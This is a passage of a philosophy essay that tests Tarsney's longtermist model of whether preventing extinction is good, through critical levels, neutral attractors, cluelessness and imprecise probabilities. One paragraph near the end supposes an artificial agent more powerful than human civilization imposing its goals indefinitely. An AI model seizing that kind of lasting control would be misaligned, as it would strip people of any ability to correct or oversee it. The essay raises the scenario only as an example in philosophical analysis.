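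The view that no amount of happiness can outweigh some pains faces two objections. Pain comes in degrees, so somewhere on the scale a tiny increase would turn a pain that happiness can outweigh into one that it can't. The view also implies that preventing one person's brief agony could justify giving up any number of happy lives, which most people find hard to accept. Defenders answer that evolution would have made us think life worth its pains whether or not it was, since creatures that thought otherwise would have left fewer descendants. That is a reason to distrust our optimism about life, but it doesn't give us a value for k.

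A smaller departure from adding up welfare also affects the sign of the future's value. According to the review *William MacAskill, What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill technically adopts a "low but positive critical level", so a new life makes the world better only if its welfare exceeds some small positive amount. The reviewer treats this as practically the same as adding up welfare, which is fair if future lives are very good. But a galaxy full of lives barely worth living would count as good on the simple total and bad on MacAskill's view.

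None of these views can refute Tarsney on his own terms, because his total welfarism lets happiness and suffering of equal size cancel out, so k is 1. A critic who accepts his framework has to argue on empirical grounds that a settled future would probably contain more suffering than happiness, or that the bad futures would be large enough to outweigh the good ones.

That still allows for an asymmetry, because the worst pains may be more intense than the greatest pleasures. If an hour of suffering were typically ten times as intense as an hour of happiness, a future would be bad on balance once people spent more than an eleventh of their time suffering, even with equal weights. The formula is the same, but k now describes how intense experiences are instead of how much they matter. The two are hard to separate in practice, because we mostly judge intensity by asking how much pleasure someone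 would want in exchange for a given pain. If someone wants ten hours of pleasure for one hour of pain, that may reflect how the pain feels, how much they think pain matters, or both.

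## What follows if the expected value is near zero, negative or unknown

None of these arguments settles whether v_s, the value of a settled star, is positive or negative on average. If the average is close to zero, public health is the better use of Tarsney's $1 million. If it is clearly negative, preventing extinction does harm. Our evidence may also not support any particular average, in which case we may be unable to use expected value to choose between the options.

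### A civilization that survives without staying good

Tarsney raised the near-zero possibility in his May 2020 draft, under the name "Neutral Attractors". An attractor is a state that a system rarely leaves. Civilization and its absence might both be attractors, while the things that make a civilization good, such as healthy norms and institutions, come and go. A galaxy could stay settled for millions of years while life in it alternated between good and bad, with an average value close to zero.

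In the draft, Tarsney answers this only with a hunch that fading influence is the more serious problem. In the 2023 paper, he drops the name and replies that the expected value of survival could be extremely close to zero only if the good and bad parts were almost exactly equal, which he calls "an improbable coincidence". He still thinks the worry deserves investigation.

If a civilization wanders between better and worse states, its expected value will end up near zero only if something pulls it back towards a middle point near zero. In a footnote about another kind of intervention, Tarsney imagines a society whose moral values follow an unbiased random walk, equally likely to improve or get worse at each step. One push upwards raises its expected position at every later time. By the same reasoning, a civilization that starts at +1 and wanders like this has an expected value of +1 forever,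 even though the range of possible values keeps widening.

A simple model with such a pull has two states. In the good state, a star is worth 300 million QALYs a year, as in Space Opera, and in the bad state it is worth −300 million. Let a be the rate at which a good civilization turns bad, and b the rate at which a bad one turns good. In the long run, civilization spends b/(a + b) of its time in the good state and the rest in the bad one, so a star's average value is

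300 million × (b − a)/(a + b)

With one nullifying event every 100,000 years (r = 10^-5), L neither beats N nor does harm only if this average is between −11 and about 9,000 QALYs, which requires (b − a)/(a + b) to be between about −4×10^-8 and 3×10^-5. If good periods last 1,000 years on average, L beats N when the average bad period is more than about three weeks shorter than that, and does harm when it is more than about forty minutes longer.

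A near-zero value would be a remarkable coincidence at this rate of nullifying events. That gives us reason to expect that survival is either very good or very bad, but no reason to expect one rather than the other.

The reply is also much weaker if nullifying events are more common. At r = 10^-4, L beats N only if a star averages more than 90 million QALYs a year, so civilization has to be in the good state at least 65 percent of the time. If it were in the good state 60 percent of the time, L would lose to N, and this would not require any coincidence.

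If civilization changes slowly, its starting state matters too. Suppose a and b are equal, so the long-run average is zero. A civilization that starts out good will probably stay good for a while, and its expected value shrinks over time by the factor e^(−2at). Switching therefore reduces L's value just as extra nullifying events at a rate of 2a would. L still beats N as long as r + 2a is below Tarsney's threshold of 0.000135. At r = 10^-5, a good civilization must turn bad less than about once every 16,000 years to meet this condition. If civilization starts out bad and changes just as slowly, L does harm instead.

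### Balanced evidence

An expected value of exactly zero need not be a coincidence if it reflects our ignorance. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves gives the example of stopping to help an old lady across the road. The delay changes who meets whom that day, and so eventually which children people conceive. Everything those children and their descendants do is then partly a result of stopping. The actual effects are unlikely to cancel out. If each adds or subtracts value at random, the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of their number.

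But we have no more reason to expect the better set of children from stopping than from walking on. Greaves argues that we should give the two possibilities equal probability, so that the unforeseeable effects contribute exactly zero to the difference in expected value. Someone could treat the future of civilization the same way, much as *Axiological Cluelessness* treats the future's total value as symmetric around zero. L would then have lower expected value than N, and our lack of evidence would be enough to explain the exact balance.

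This relies on a principle of indifference, according to which we should think two possibilities equally likely if our evidence favours neither. The principle gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. In Greaves's example, someone is about to take a book from a shelf. If we consider only "red" and "not red", the chance of a red book seems to be a half, but if we list every colour it is much lower. Similarly, dividing futures into good and bad gives a good future a probability of one half, while dividing them into good, bad for people and bad mainly for animals gives it one third.

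A more important difficulty is that our evidence about the future isn't symmetric in the way our evidence about the old lady is. We know of particular reasons to expect a good future, such as people's tendency to pursue what they want, and to expect a bad one, such as the way they treat animals. We don't know how to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves calls cases like this complex, and thinks indifference doesn't apply to them.

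Even if the reasons did balance, a small change in probability would upset the balance. If someone gives equal probability to Space Opera and to a future as bad as Space Opera is good, then at r = 10^-5, L beats N once the probability of the good future rises from 50 to about 50.0015 percent. Something we know about people, animals or technology very likely justifies a change at least that large in one direction or the other.

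### If survival does harm

If the average is clearly negative, we should not choose L, but longtermism could still be true, because it requires only that what we ought to do depends mainly on the far future. If L is worth −33,200 V and N is worth 1 V, the far future determines the choice between them as strongly as it would if L were worth +33,200 V.

This defence is incomplete if avoiding L is all we can do to improve the far future. Someone who has ruled L out still has to choose between public health and other ways of spending the money. If none of those has predictable long-term effects, the choice depends on their near-term effects. Longtermism therefore needs some other way to affect the far future, such as making bad futures less likely.

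Tarsney treats this as a dispute longtermists can have among themselves. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Christian Tarsney on future bias and a possible solution to moral fanaticism*, he says the most straightforward way to argue that existential risk should rank lower among longtermist priorities is to deny that humanity's survival is very good in expectation. He mentions the possibility that we would "just spread suffering to the stars".

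Taken literally, a negative v_s would also make raising the risk of extinction a benefit. Total welfarism has no separate rule against killing, so anyone who rejects this conclusion no matter how bad the future is has to add such a rule or give up the framework. But even within the framework, extinction is usually a poor way to avoid suffering, because it removes the good futures along with the bad. Suppose survival is equally likely to lead to a future worth +1 or one worth −2, so its expected value is −0.5. Certain extinction would raise the expected value to zero. Preventing only the bad future would raise it to 0.5 if nothing replaced that future, and to 1 if a future worth +1 did.

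### Aiming at a better future

Tarsney built his model so that it could apply to other goals. The target state S could be a settled universe without astronomical suffering, and the alternative could be a settled universe with it. The speed of settlement, the starting date, the density of stars and the end date would stay the same, but we would have to re-estimate the other four parameters, p, v_e, v_s and r.

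Both v_e and v_s would now measure the difference between a better and a worse civilization, on Earth and on other stars respectively. If the better one is as good as Space Opera and the worse one is as bad as Space Opera is good, v_s is 600 million QALYs per star per year, twice the original figure. Its sign is much less doubtful, because the target is by definition better than its alternative. However, we would still need to know that trying to reach the target made it more likely.

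For p, we would need to know how much $1 million reduces the chance of the worse civilization. This may be lower than Tarsney's figure for extinction, for which he assumes that all of humanity's effort would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. If astronomical suffering has only a 1 percent chance of happening, lowering that chance by one percentage point would eliminate the risk. If all of humanity's effort could remove only a tenth of the risk, p would be 2×10^-15 instead of 2×10^-14.

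The rate r would have to include every event that ends the difference between the two civilizations. Extinction ends it because nobody is left to suffer or flourish. A reform that improves the bad civilization, or a decline that makes the good one bad, also ends it. If each of these three events happens once every 100,000 years on average, the total rate is 3×10^-5 per year. With p at 2×10^-15, spending $1 million on the new goal is then worth about 82 V, still far more than N. But if reform and decline each happened once every 1,000 years, the same spending would be worth less than a thousandth of a valon.

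Tarsney thinks that changes of this kind are less likely to last than preventing extinction. People can undo a reform fairly easily, or achieve it later if it fails now. In the interview, he is inclined to think that the path to an excellent future is either nearly inevitable or nearly impossible. If people who discover what is good tend to act on it, good values will probably spread without our help, but if evolution shapes people's motives in the long run, moral arguments will make little lasting difference. He warns against being too confident in this dilemma, since we might be able to influence values before they become fixed.

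Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's idea of non-extinction attractor states is meant for such cases. These are conditions in which civilization survives and which would persist once established, and they may include some political institutions. In another talk, *Can we predictably improve the far future?* (2019), Tarsney gives the example of an artificial agent more powerful than all of human civilization, which could impose its goals indefinitely. Those goals might still drift as errors built up in its code or its copies competed, although error-correcting codes might prevent this.

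If an agent like that made the universe bad, it could stay bad for as long as extinction would last. Friedman and colleagues point out that Tarsney's examples don't cover work to prevent such outcomes, and argue that this work would strengthen the case for longtermism if it reliably made those outcomes less likely. The possibility of a very bad future can therefore weaken the case for L while strengthening the case for other attempts to influence the far future.

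But these alternatives face a version of the original worry. If civilizations switch quickly between good and bad states, putting one in a good state achieves little. To have a lasting effect, we would have to change the rates of switching, for example by building institutions that make it harder for tyranny to return, and those institutions would have to survive.

### When the evidence supports no single number

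Tarsney seems unsure whether the evidence suggests a good or a bad future. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he is sceptical of extending past trends. Someone who looked at farmed animals might conclude that civilization's effect on the world is getting steadily worse, but factory farming could disappear within a century. If most wild animals have terrible lives, the destruction of their habitats might suggest that the effect is getting better, but that destruction has to stop when no habitat is left. He finds it natural to think that people tend to pursue the good more than the bad, but sees no scientific reason why minds in general should.

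Tarsney's model requires us to turn considerations like these into precise probabilities. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that our evidence about the long-term effects of our actions is often too poor to do this. He calls it naive to think we can deal with the problem just by maximizing expected value. We could instead represent our beliefs with the set of all probability functions that our evidence allows. Each function gives its own expected value for v_s, so the set gives a range.

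Suppose the range runs from −100 million to 300 million QALYs per star per year. At r = 10^-5, L is then worth between about −11,000 V and 33,200 V. Under the maximality rule, which Mogensen considers plausible, we should prefer one option to another only if the first has a higher expected value on every function in the set. L is better than N on some functions and worse on others, so we should have no preference between them and may choose either.

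This case differs from a tie, because if L and N were exactly equally good, doubling N's value would make N better. With the range above, L would still be better on some functions even if N were worth 100 V. This case also differs from expecting v_s to be zero, which makes N better by almost a whole valon. Mogensen discusses a narrower rule that permits only options that are best on at least one function, but it also permits both L and N here.

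Tarsney's minimum probabilities don't remove the problem, because many probability functions satisfy every one of them and still make L harmful.

This uncertainty also affects public health. Mogensen compares a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria with one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. Saving lives with bed nets could raise or lower the future population, and a larger population could be good or bad in the long run. He concludes that someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the bed nets.

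Tarsney avoids this in his model by fixing N's value at 1 V and ignoring its long-term side effects. But at r = 10^-5 and with his value for a settled star, a change of only 6×10^-19 in civilization's chance of survival is worth as much as N's direct effects. If we don't know whether public health spending makes survival slightly more or less likely, or whether survival is good, we may not know whether N is better than doing nothing.

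There may also be possibilities that nobody has thought of. In a 2019 talk, Tarsney compares us to someone in 1800 trying to predict the distant future without knowing about evolution or computers. Buhler (2025) argues in *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* that Mogensen understates our uncertainty by leaving out such unknown considerations. Mogensen also leaves out what aliens might do with the space we could have settled. In Tarsney's model, the arrival of aliens ends L's effect regardless of what they are like. But our survival could be good even if our own future were bad, if aliens would cause more suffering than we would, or bad despite a good future for us if they would cause less.

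People who prefer precise probabilities can reply that we have to choose anyway, and that a rough estimate is better than none. Greaves takes this reply seriously, writing that simply estimating the total value of each option "may in the end be the correct" response (quoted in Lewis 2023, *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*). Ranges also need limits, and defending −100 million as the lowest reasonable expectation is no easier than defending a single best guess. Mogensen suggests that probability functions could belong to the set to different degrees, but we would then have to decide how much a partial member counts.

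The two approaches differ over whether to research the sign of the future. Suppose we give equal probability to Space Opera and to an equally bad future, and a study will move the probability of the good one to either 50.1 or 49.9 percent. At r = 10^-5, good news would make L worth about 66 V, and after bad news we could still choose N. Waiting for the result would therefore raise the expected value of our $1 million from 1 V to about 34 V, before counting the cost of the study. That gives someone who uses precise probabilities a strong reason to do the research. Someone who doubts that our evidence could ever distinguish 49.9 percent from 50.1 percent would expect the study not to change the choice.
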